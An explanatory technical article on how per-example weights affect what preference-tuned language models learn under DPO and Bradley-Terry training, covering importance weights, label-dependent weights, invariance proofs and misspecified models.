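# Do per-example weights change what preference-tuned models learn?

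## What is a per-example weight in preference tuning?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers. Preference tuning then trains it on comparisons. A person, or another model in place of a person, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, responses and label together form a preference pair. The response marked as better is the chosen one, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected one, $y_l$.

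Some preference pairs are much more useful for training than others. One may set a correct answer against a dangerous one, another may contain two almost equally good answers, and a third may be mislabelled. Many methods therefore multiply each pair's loss, the quantity that training reduces, by a positive number called a per-example weight. A pair with weight 3 shapes the model more than a pair with weight 1 in the first training step, but it is much less clear whether it has more influence on the finished model.

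### From comparisons to a loss

Most preference tuning rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

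Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs a score for each response, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. A number, $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty.

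Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalized problem has a known solution, in which the best language model $\pi$ takes the reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a normalizing constant. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reward margin of a pair, written entirely in the language model's own probabilities:

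$$m = \beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters being trained, and $s_\theta$ is how much training has raised a response's log-probability above the reference model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default.

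### The weighted loss and its gradient

With a weight $w_i$ on pair $i$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(m_i)$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of this sum, and the chain rule gives that gradient in two steps. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the margin itself is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Together:

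$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_w = -\beta \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)\big]$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of a pair's update, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factors in front of the bracket set the size of the update. Plain DPO sets every $w_i$ to 1 but keeps the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, so it already weights its pairs. The effective weight of a pair is $w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)$.

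The built-in factor changes during training. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, the model starts as a copy of the reference, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a factor of one half. The factor falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, and it rises to 0.88 if the model pushes a pair the wrong way, to −2. A larger weight makes a pair's margin grow faster, which shrinks the factor and offsets some of the weight's effect. For example, a pair with weight 3 starts with three times the pull of a pair with weight 1, but once its margin reaches about 1.6, its pull has dropped to what the weight-1 pair had at the start.

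This factor is literally a weight. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) shows that DPO has the same gradient as a simple difference of log-likelihoods multiplied by the factor, provided that one recomputes the factor at each step and treats it as a constant when differentiating. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the factor, which is equivalent to DPO with the factor held fixed. Training then does not ease off on pairs that the model has already learned. On a summarization task, the resulting model produced a few words followed by "when" repeated dozens of times.

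### Where the weights come from

The oldest method for choosing weights comes from statistics. If the training data come from one population and the model will face another, one can weight each example by its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the training population. This ratio is called an importance weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) proves that the weighted average loss on the training population then equals the unweighted average loss on the target population.

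For preference pairs the ratio has a convenient form. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered responses that an old model $\pi^1$ wrote and a newer model $\pi^i$ for which the reward model should be accurate. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

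The annotator's probability of picking the winner appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Swapping the two responses does not change $w$. This makes $w$ a label-independent weight, which depends on the prompt and the two responses but not on which response won.

In a related scheme, *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the current model's probabilities of the two responses, adjusted for length, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The aim is to make old data resemble the current model's own output. However, the weight is not divided by the responses' probabilities under the model that generated them. Ackermann and colleagues show that it is therefore a correct importance weight only if that model gave every response equal probability, which no useful language model does.

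Other weights draw on the annotation itself. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied a reward model's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to whether annotators called the winner slightly better, better or much better. This weight is label-dependent because it reflects the strength of the annotators' preference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that give less weight to pairs whose labels look unreliable, for instance because annotators lacked confidence, and methods that give more weight to whichever group of people the model currently serves worst. A reliability weight is label-dependent if it is based on annotator agreement, but not if it is based only on an estimate of how ambiguous the prompt is.

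Weights also differ in whether they stay fixed during training. A strength of 3 stays fixed, but a weight based on the current model's probabilities or on a group's current loss changes as the model does, so a theorem about fixed weights may not apply to it.

### Copies, deletions and step size

Giving a pair a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it, so a pair with weight 3 contributes exactly as much to the summed loss as three copies would. Wang and colleagues interpret their own method this way. If training computes the gradient over the whole dataset before each step, weighting the pair and copying it have the same effect.

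In small-batch training, giving an example a weight of $h$ can have a different effect from including $h$ copies of it. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, observed that multiplying one gradient step by $h$ generally differs from taking $h$ steps, because the gradient changes after each step. Suppose a toy model's only parameter is the margin $m$ of a single pair, starting at zero, and the learning rate is 1. One step with weight 10 moves the margin to 5, while ten ordinary steps move it to about 2.3, because the factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows. The gap is small with weights of 2 or 3 and the tiny learning rates of preference tuning, but a few very large weights can move a model far past where the copies would have taken it.

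Filtering out an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most widely and the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to a tie. Removing a pair is more drastic than giving it a small positive weight, because a removed pair has no effect on the model however long training lasts.

Multiplying every pair's weight by the same factor doesn't change the relative emphasis on different pairs. Doubling every $w_i$ doubles the gradient, which under plain gradient descent is the same as doubling the learning rate. Optimizers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues use by default, divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a common factor nearly cancels. A run with weights of 1, 2 and 3 may differ from an unweighted run in overall step size as well as in emphasis, unless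 the experimenter rescales the weights to average 1 or tunes the learning rate separately for each run.

### Look-alikes inside the logistic function

Papers often discuss weights together with several other methods that assign a number to each pair. These methods behave differently because they put the number inside the logistic function. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the common ones for reward models. If $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $k$ is the strength of preference, a weight gives the loss $-k \log \sigma(\Delta)$, while a margin term, which Meta used for Llama 2, gives $-\log \sigma(\Delta - k)$.

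With a margin term of 3, the gradient factor is $\sigma(3-\Delta)$ instead of $\sigma(-\Delta)$. This is 1.9 times the ordinary factor at equal rewards and nearly 18 times at a gap of 5. A fixed weight multiplies the factor by the same amount at every gap and sets no target gap, whereas the margin term keeps the factor above 0.5 until the gap reaches 3. Soft labels are closer to weighting, since they count the pair with weight 0.95, say, and the same pair with its label reversed with weight 0.05. Together, these two terms pull the gap toward a finite value, here about 2.9.

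Giving each pair its own beta is also similar to per-example weighting, but not equivalent. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *SP^2DPO* that in general no set of fixed weights reproduces its gradients, because beta changes both the size of a pair's push on the model and how quickly that push fades. Their betas range from 0.03 to 0.3. At the start of training, a pair with a beta of 0.3 pushes ten times as hard as one with a beta of 0.03. Once each pair's log-probability ratio has moved by 20 in favour of the chosen response, the low-beta pair pushes about fourteen times as hard as the high-beta pair.

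Token weights apply within a response, whose log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the individual terms of that sum by weights, so that tokens likely to carry label noise count for less. *GAW-PO* (2026) does something similar for the rejected response only, with weights between 0 and 1. Both methods redefine the reward margin, because the same model probabilities give different margins under different token weights. A token-weighted loss therefore fits a different reward, whereas a per-example weight leaves the definition of the reward unchanged and changes how much each pair counts in fitting it.

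### Three senses of "what the model learns"

Whether weights change what a model learns depends on what one measures, and at least three measurements are in use. They can disagree badly.

The coarsest measure is ranking, which checks whether the model places the chosen response above the rejected one. It has two versions. Reward accuracy counts the pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy, which Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, counts the pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 units higher than the chosen one, and training closes 5 of those units. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, but the rejected response is still far more likely. The margin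 would have to exceed 2 for the chosen response to become more likely. Chen and colleagues found that training rarely flips a wrong ranking in this way. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with DPO, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss.

The implicit reward's accuracy can also be modest. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for a dedicated reward model built on a Llama model of the same size.

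The margin also implies a preference probability, $\sigma(m)$, a finer measure that can be compared with the share of people who prefer the chosen response. If three in four people prefer it, the ideal margin is $\log 3$, about 1.1. By a formula that Chen and colleagues derive, a model at that ideal with $\beta = 0.1$ has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $3^{10}$, about 59,000. The margin does not determine the probability of either response on its own. It can grow because the chosen response became more likely, because the rejected one became less likely, or because both became less likely and the rejected one fell further. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that weighting pairs by their likelihood keeps this relative objective, and the same is true of any per-example weight on the DPO loss.

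The last possibility is common. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. In one setting, training increased Llama-3-8B's preference for "Yes" over "No" but lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03.

Users see a model's behaviour, which is the responses it writes to new prompts. Evaluators usually measure behaviour by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. Chen and colleagues found that win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in DPO training, but win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both from one family of losses, so the two need not conflict.

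Preference training can widen the margin between two responses while making the model's behaviour worse. The clearest example is a safety experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the training pairs contained two similar refusals, and pushing them apart moved probability from refusals to compliance. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar, by a measure computed from the model's internal representations, prevented the drop. This is equivalent to setting those pairs' weights to zero in the weighted loss.

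## When does weighting leave the ideal solution unchanged?

Suppose developers could collect unlimited labels and train until the loss was as low as possible. Under a few assumptions, a large family of weights would then make no difference, because the same model would minimize both the weighted and unweighted losses. But several popular weighting schemes violate one of these assumptions.

### The proof

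The words "chosen" and "rejected" already contain the label, so the argument needs neutral names. Call the two responses $a$ and $b$, in an order that does not depend on which one won. Let $p$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers $a$, and let $u$ be the model's reward for $a$ minus its reward for $b$. A share $p$ of the labels contributes $-\log\sigma(u)$ and the rest contribute $-\log\sigma(-u)$, so the expected loss of the pair is

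$$L(u) = -p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u), \qquad L'(u) = \sigma(u) - p$$

The derivative is zero exactly where the predicted probability $\sigma(u)$ equals $p$. Solving for the reward gap gives $u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the preference, which is about 0.85 when $p = 0.7$. The second derivative, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, is always positive, so this is the only minimum.

If we multiply the loss by a positive weight $w$ that depends on the prompt and the two responses but not on which response won, the derivative becomes $w\,(\sigma(u)-p)$. This is zero at the same point as before, so the weight changes how steep the loss is but not where its minimum lies.

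Training has to fit many pairs with one set of parameters $\theta$, so the argument needs one more step. Subtracting a pair's minimum loss from its expected loss leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise. If pair $z$ occurs with frequency $q(z)$, the weighted loss exceeds its lowest conceivable value by

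$$\sum_z q(z)\,w(z)\,D\big(p_z \,\|\, \sigma(u_z(\theta))\big)$$

In a well-specified model class, some setting $\theta^*$ reproduces every $p_z$. Every term is then zero at $\theta^*$, regardless of the weights. Any other setting that makes the sum zero must also match $p_z$ on every pair that occurs and has positive weight. Both losses therefore have the same minimizers. In *Lecture 3* (2024), Tian gives this argument for maximum likelihood in general and credits Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) with the first analysis.

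If 70 of 100 annotators prefer $a$ and a developer keeps a random half of their labels, about 70% of the remaining labels still favour $a$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to prove more generally that selecting pairs without regard to the winner leaves each pair's preference probability unchanged. A label-independent weight has the same effect, but it scales each pair's contribution instead of keeping or dropping the pair.

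*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) shows that, for DPO, matching every preference probability recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. Normalizing the model's probabilities removes that constant, which leaves a single ideal language model. Tripling the weight of every coding prompt therefore doesn't change the ideal model.

### What the proof assumes

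The proof uses the expected loss, which requires unlimited labels. With one label per pair, the observed share of wins is 0 or 1, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. The proof also assumes that training finds the global minimum, and weights can change how quickly it gets there. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) found that, with exact gradients, DPO converges linearly when pairs are sampled uniformly, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The paper's own sampler gives quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles each step.

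The model class must be well-specified, and a Bradley-Terry model can represent only some patterns of preference. Among three responses, the reward gap between $a$ and $c$ must equal the gap between $a$ and $b$ plus the gap between $b$ and $c$. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 70% of the time and $b$ to $c$ 70% of the time, the model can only predict 84% for $a$ over $c$. If the true figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, and the weights influence how large the error is on each. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ideal solution can be independent of how often each response is sampled when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best reward model depends on sampling when they don't. Both results are relevant to weights, because tripling a pair's weight changes the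 expected loss exactly as tripling its frequency would.

Rewards are comparable only if enough pairs keep a positive weight. The responses to a prompt can be drawn as points, with a line between two points whenever their comparison occurs and has positive weight. If a path of lines links every two points, adding up the reward gaps along these paths determines every reward up to the shared constant. If a filter removes every comparison between the group $\{a,b\}$ and the group $\{c,d\}$, the loss no longer depends on the reward gap between $a$ and $c$, so something other than the preference labels will determine that gap.

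Unlimited sampling from a language model avoids this problem because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, the model gives every possible response a positive probability. But real datasets often contain only one pair per prompt. The theorem then covers only that pair's margin, and the probabilities of all other responses depend on how the network generalizes.

Whether weighting leaves the ideal solution unchanged also depends on the logistic loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss instead, and Chen, He and colleagues derive its exact solution. For a single pair, the ideal gap under IPO is proportional to $p - \tfrac12$ rather than to the log-odds. Suppose the true rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 0 and −3. Then $p - \tfrac12$ is 0.23 for $a$ over $b$, 0.45 for $b$ over $c$ and 0.48 for $a$ over $c$. The first two would have to add up to the third,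 but they add up to 0.68, so IPO can't fit all three pairs exactly even though these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. By the paper's formula, IPO's gap between $a$ and $b$ is 0.16 (times a scale constant) if training samples the three responses equally often, and 0.07 if 80% of the sampled responses are $c$. DPO's ideal gap is 1 in both cases.

### Weights that depend on the winner

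The last condition is that the weight must not depend on which response won. Let $w_a$ be the average weight of labels that favour $a$, and $w_b$ the average weight of labels that favour $b$. Setting the derivative of the weighted expected loss to zero now gives

$$p\,w_a\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) = (1-p)\,w_b\,\sigma(u) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_a}{w_b}$$

Qu and colleagues derive this formula for DPO. Only the ratio of the two averages matters, so even random weights leave the ideal solution unchanged if their average for a pair is the same whichever response wins.

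Suppose $p = 0.7$, and wins of the favoured response get a weight of 2 while its losses get a weight of 1. The target probability rises from 0.70 to $1.4/1.7 = 0.82$, and the log-odds rise by $\log 2$, about 0.69. In DPO, the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios to the reference model has to grow by this increase divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the weight's effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference grows by an extra 6.9 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes the ideal model's odds of writing $a$ instead of $b$ $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as high as they would be without the weight.

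Ordinary classifiers behave the same way. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) proves that giving one class a weight of $\rho$ moves the ideal log-odds by $\log\rho$, and gives a formula for recovering the original probability. With $\rho = 2$, the formula turns a predicted probability of 0.82 back into 0.70. Users can correct a classifier's scores this way after training, but in DPO the shift is part of the language model's own probabilities, so its responses come from the shifted model.

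A label-dependent weight can also make a well-specified problem misspecified. For example, doubling the weight whenever the longer response wins shifts the log-odds of each comparison by $\log 2$ towards the longer response. If $a$ is longer than $b$ and $b$ is longer than $c$, the shifts from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ add up to $2\log 2$, but the direct comparison of $a$ and $c$ shifts by only $\log 2$, so no set of rewards can fit all three comparisons.

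#### Strength of preference

Weighting by the strength of the annotator's preference, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, changes the ideal solution unless a response's wins and losses have the same average weight, even though the same rule applies to both responses. Suppose annotators say $a$ is much better than $b$ 50% of the time, slightly better 20% of the time and slightly worse 30% of the time. If strong preferences have a weight of 3 and slight ones a weight of 1, the wins of $a$ have a total weight of $1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7$ and its losses 0.3. The target is then $1.7/2.0 = 0.85$, although only 70% of annotators prefer $a$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of $a$ against $b$ in the ideal model are about 7,100 times what they would be without weights.

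Weighting would not shift the ideal solution if the losses of $a$ were strong as often as its wins. That is unlikely for most pairs with a clear favourite. If annotators perceive a real difference in quality plus some random noise, the better response will tend to win by more than it loses by, so strength weights will exaggerate existing preferences.

Strength weights can also reverse a majority preference. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer $a$ and 40% strongly prefer $b$, the same weights give $a$ a target of $0.6/1.8 = 0.33$. Some developers may want this, since it counts intensity of feeling as well as votes. But it is a different goal from predicting what share of people prefer each response, and unlimited data would not remove the difference. How much strength weights change real models has to be measured.

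#### Unreliable labels

Sometimes the weights are meant to shift the solution. Suppose the true preference for $a$ is 0.7, but 20% of labels are flipped at random. The observed share of wins for $a$ is then $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. Lowering the weight of the whole pair leaves its target at 0.62, because the weight doesn't depend on the label. Restoring 0.70 requires giving the labels that favour $a$ about 1.43 times the weight of the others.

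Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights of this kind recover the solution that DPO would reach on clean labels. But computing the right ratio requires the clean probability, which training is supposed to find. Their practical method trains a small network to choose the weights from the current model's rewards. The method checks those weights by testing whether the model's preferences stay consistent when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back.

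Flipped labels are hard to recognize. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an observer who knows a pair's true reward gap $d$ and must decide from one label whether it was flipped, given a 50% chance that it was. The lowest possible error rate is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 30% for a pair with a true preference of 0.7. On such pairs, many labels that contradict the model correctly record a minority preference, and reducing their weight pushes the target above 0.7.

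### Weights that change with the model

A weight can depend on the model being trained and still leave the ideal solution in place. WPO's weight, the product of the two responses' adjusted probabilities, doesn't depend on the winner, and Zhou and colleagues stop the gradient through it, holding it constant within each step. The expected update from a pair is then proportional to

$$w_\theta\,\big(\sigma(u_\theta)-p\big)\,\nabla_\theta u_\theta$$

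At the ideal solution, the middle factor is zero for every pair. Expected updates therefore leave the model unchanged whatever the weights are, which makes the ideal solution a fixed point.

The ideal solution is the only fixed point if each response's reward is a free parameter and the positively weighted pairs connect all the responses. This is because any fixed point is also a stationary point of the ordinary loss whose weights are held fixed at their values there. With fixed positive weights, that loss has only one stationary point, apart from a constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards. Uniqueness isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because its parameters are shared between responses and its loss can have other stationary points.

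If the gradient also flows through the weight, the product rule adds a second term, the pair's loss times $\nabla_\theta w_\theta$. This term does not vanish at the ideal solution, because people disagree and some loss is unavoidable. At $p = 0.7$, the lowest expected loss is 0.61. Training could reduce the weighted loss by making both responses less probable, which shrinks the weight without changing the reward gap. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* stops the gradient through the weight to prevent training from lowering the loss by changing the weight.

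Stopping the gradient through the weight doesn't preserve the ideal solution if the weight depends on how well the model agrees with the label. For example, a scheme might emphasize hard examples by giving each label a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the winning response's margin. Labels for $a$ then have weight $\sigma(-u)$ and labels for $b$ have weight $\sigma(u)$, so $\log(w_a/w_b) = -u$. Substituting this into the log-odds formula gives $u^* = \tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The scheme halves every ideal reward gap, so a preference of 0.70 becomes 0.60.

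The opposite scheme, which gives more weight to labels the model already finds plausible, is worse. With a weight of $\sigma(m)$, the log-odds formula becomes $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + u$, which has no solution unless $p$ is exactly one half. Even if only 51% of people prefer $a$, the model's margin grows without limit.

Milder versions of this feedback occur in practice. Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, keeps full trust in labels that match the model's preferences and reduces trust in labels that strongly conflict with them, sometimes enough to reverse those labels. They observe that reducing trust in these labels makes the margins larger when the model is refitted, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels. To prevent this, they divide the margins by an estimate of their spread before computing the weights. In fine-tuning with 10–30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO had a higher win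 rate than DPO trained on the labels before flipping. Undoing the flips alone could not explain this, so the method probably also corrected errors in the original labels or gained from stretching the margins.

### TUR-DPO

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) shows how these conditions apply to a complete method. The method breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links that support them, then estimates how uncertain the graph is. A pair's weight falls as the average uncertainty of its two graphs rises, but stays between 0.05 and 1. Swapping the winner and loser leaves this average, and therefore the weight, unchanged. According to the paper, weights that are independent of the label, given the pair, make the estimate Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it recovers the true preference probabilities.

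However, TUR-DPO also adds a score for reasoning quality inside the logistic function. When the loss is minimized, the language model's reward gap plus this score must equal the log-odds. If the log-odds are 0.85 and the score contributes 0.5, the language model only has to learn a gap of 0.35. The predicted preference is still correct, but the ideal language model differs from DPO's.

Abas and colleagues also consider weights that depend on labels, for example because hard questions produce both fragile graphs and labelling mistakes. They bound the resulting bias by $(1-w_{\min})\,\epsilon$, up to a constant, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight and $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong labels. With their floor of 0.05 and 10% wrong labels, this is 0.095, against 0.1 with no floor, so the floor barely lowers the bound. The bound also covers only bias from labelling errors. It is zero when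 every label is correct, yet a weight of 1 on wins and 0.5 on losses would still shift the log-odds by $\log 2$.

Their advice on feedback is more useful. They recommend computing weights with a frozen or delayed copy of the model, repeating the run with randomized weights, and checking whether the weights become more correlated with the model's confidence over time.

Their experiments also test weighting with and without the added score. On the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, plain DPO solved 58.7% and weighted DPO without the score solved 58.9%, a difference well within sampling error. Weighting alone did reduce calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.101 to 0.091. With the score, removing the weights lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 60.3%. The similar accuracy without the score fits the invariance result, but the drop with the score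 suggests that weights can matter in combination with other changes to the loss.

### The cost of unnecessary weights

Weights that leave the ideal solution alone still make it harder to estimate from limited data. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate, if the weights are unrelated to how informative each example is. When half the pairs have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 3, the average weight is 2 and the average squared weight is 5. The effective sample is $4/5$, or 80%, of the real one, so the developer has in effect thrown away a fifth of the labels. If 1% of pairs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, only about 4% of the sample is left.

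Importance weights for long responses can be even more uneven, because each weight is a product of probability ratios for every token. If a new model gives each token of a 200-token response a 5% higher probability than the old one did, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues derive for their weighted reward model grows in proportion to the largest weight. They mention a standard remedy, which is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino describe this as accepting some bias in exchange for stability. In the well-specified case, though, flattening doesn't change the ideal solution, because the weights are still positive and independent of the label.

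Shimodaira proved in 2000 that, when the model is correctly specified, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights all examples equally, is the best member of the family of weighted estimators as the sample grows, even if the model will face a different population. When the model is misspecified, the importance weight is best in large samples. For moderate samples, he found that the best choice lies between these two, and he proposed selecting it with an estimate of the expected loss.

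Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the well-specified result to finite samples and to every possible algorithm. They show that unweighted maximum likelihood has an excess loss on the target population of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much an example from the training or target population reveals about the parameters. If the populations are the same, the trace is simply the number of parameters. It grows when the target population depends on parameters about which the training data reveal little. Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the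 worst case. Intuitively, every example carries information about the same true parameters, and reducing the weight of examples that look unlike the target discards some of it.

Ge and colleagues' main theorem covers logistic regression, and therefore Bradley-Terry reward models that are linear in fixed features. It is less clear whether it covers language models. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, but the theorem also requires a loss with a unique minimum and a sample size above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Zhou and colleagues tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 63,000 pairs, far fewer pairs than parameters. Ge and colleagues also cite work on kernel methods, another flexible class of models, in which the unweighted estimate is provably not the best.

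## What if the model cannot represent the preferences exactly?

The invariance proof assumes that some parameter setting reproduces every preference probability. If none does, some predictions must be wrong, and the weights affect which ones.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the truth is the curve $y = x^2$, the model can only fit straight lines, and the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The ordinary least-squares line misses the two outer points by 0.33 and the middle one by 0.67. If the first point gets a weight of 10 instead of 1, the line misses it by only 0.04 but misses the other two by 0.78 and 0.39. These points contain no noise, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. If they had all been on one straight line, least squares would have returned that line with any positive weights.

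Choosing the inputs has the same effect as weighting them. The best line has a slope of −1 if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and +1 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A line fitted on the first range will therefore predict a fall on the second, where the curve rises.

Halbert White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that, under mild conditions, a maximum likelihood estimate converges as the data grow even when no model in the class matches the truth. It converges to the model in the class with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over the population that supplied the data. Weighting the data amounts to changing that population, so it generally changes which model the estimate converges to.

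Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for Bradley-Terry training. It minimizes the sum of divergences from the invariance proof, in which each pair counts in proportion to how often it is compared. With weights, the solution satisfies

$$\sum_z q(z)\,w(z)\,\big[\sigma(u_z(\theta)) - p_z\big]\,\nabla_\theta u_z(\theta) = 0$$

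If the model class can represent the preferences exactly, the errors on all pairs can be zero at once. Otherwise, the weighted errors only have to cancel out, so a small error on a heavily weighted pair can balance larger errors on pairs with less weight.

### Preferences that no rewards can reproduce

A model may be unable to represent the preferences exactly because they violate the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the violation by summing the log-odds around a triangle of responses: $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, then $c$ over $a$. Reward gaps always sum to zero around a triangle. They prove that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model if and only if the log-odds also sum to zero on essentially every triangle.

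In the earlier example with preferences of 70%, 70% and 75%, the log-odds add up to 0.60. Under the bound that Wills and colleagues derive, the best possible rewards then add at most 0.003 to the average loss if training samples the three responses equally often. That is tiny next to the unavoidable loss of 0.61 on any 70% preference, so there is little error for weights to redistribute.

Cyclic preferences are a harder case. No response is really the best, so the developer's weights determine which one gets the highest reward. Suppose people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each 70% of the time. With equal weights, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. With a weight of 10 on the comparison of $a$ and $b$, the fit puts $a$ first, $c$ in the middle and $b$ last. Moving that weight to the comparison of $b$ and $c$ puts $b$ first instead.

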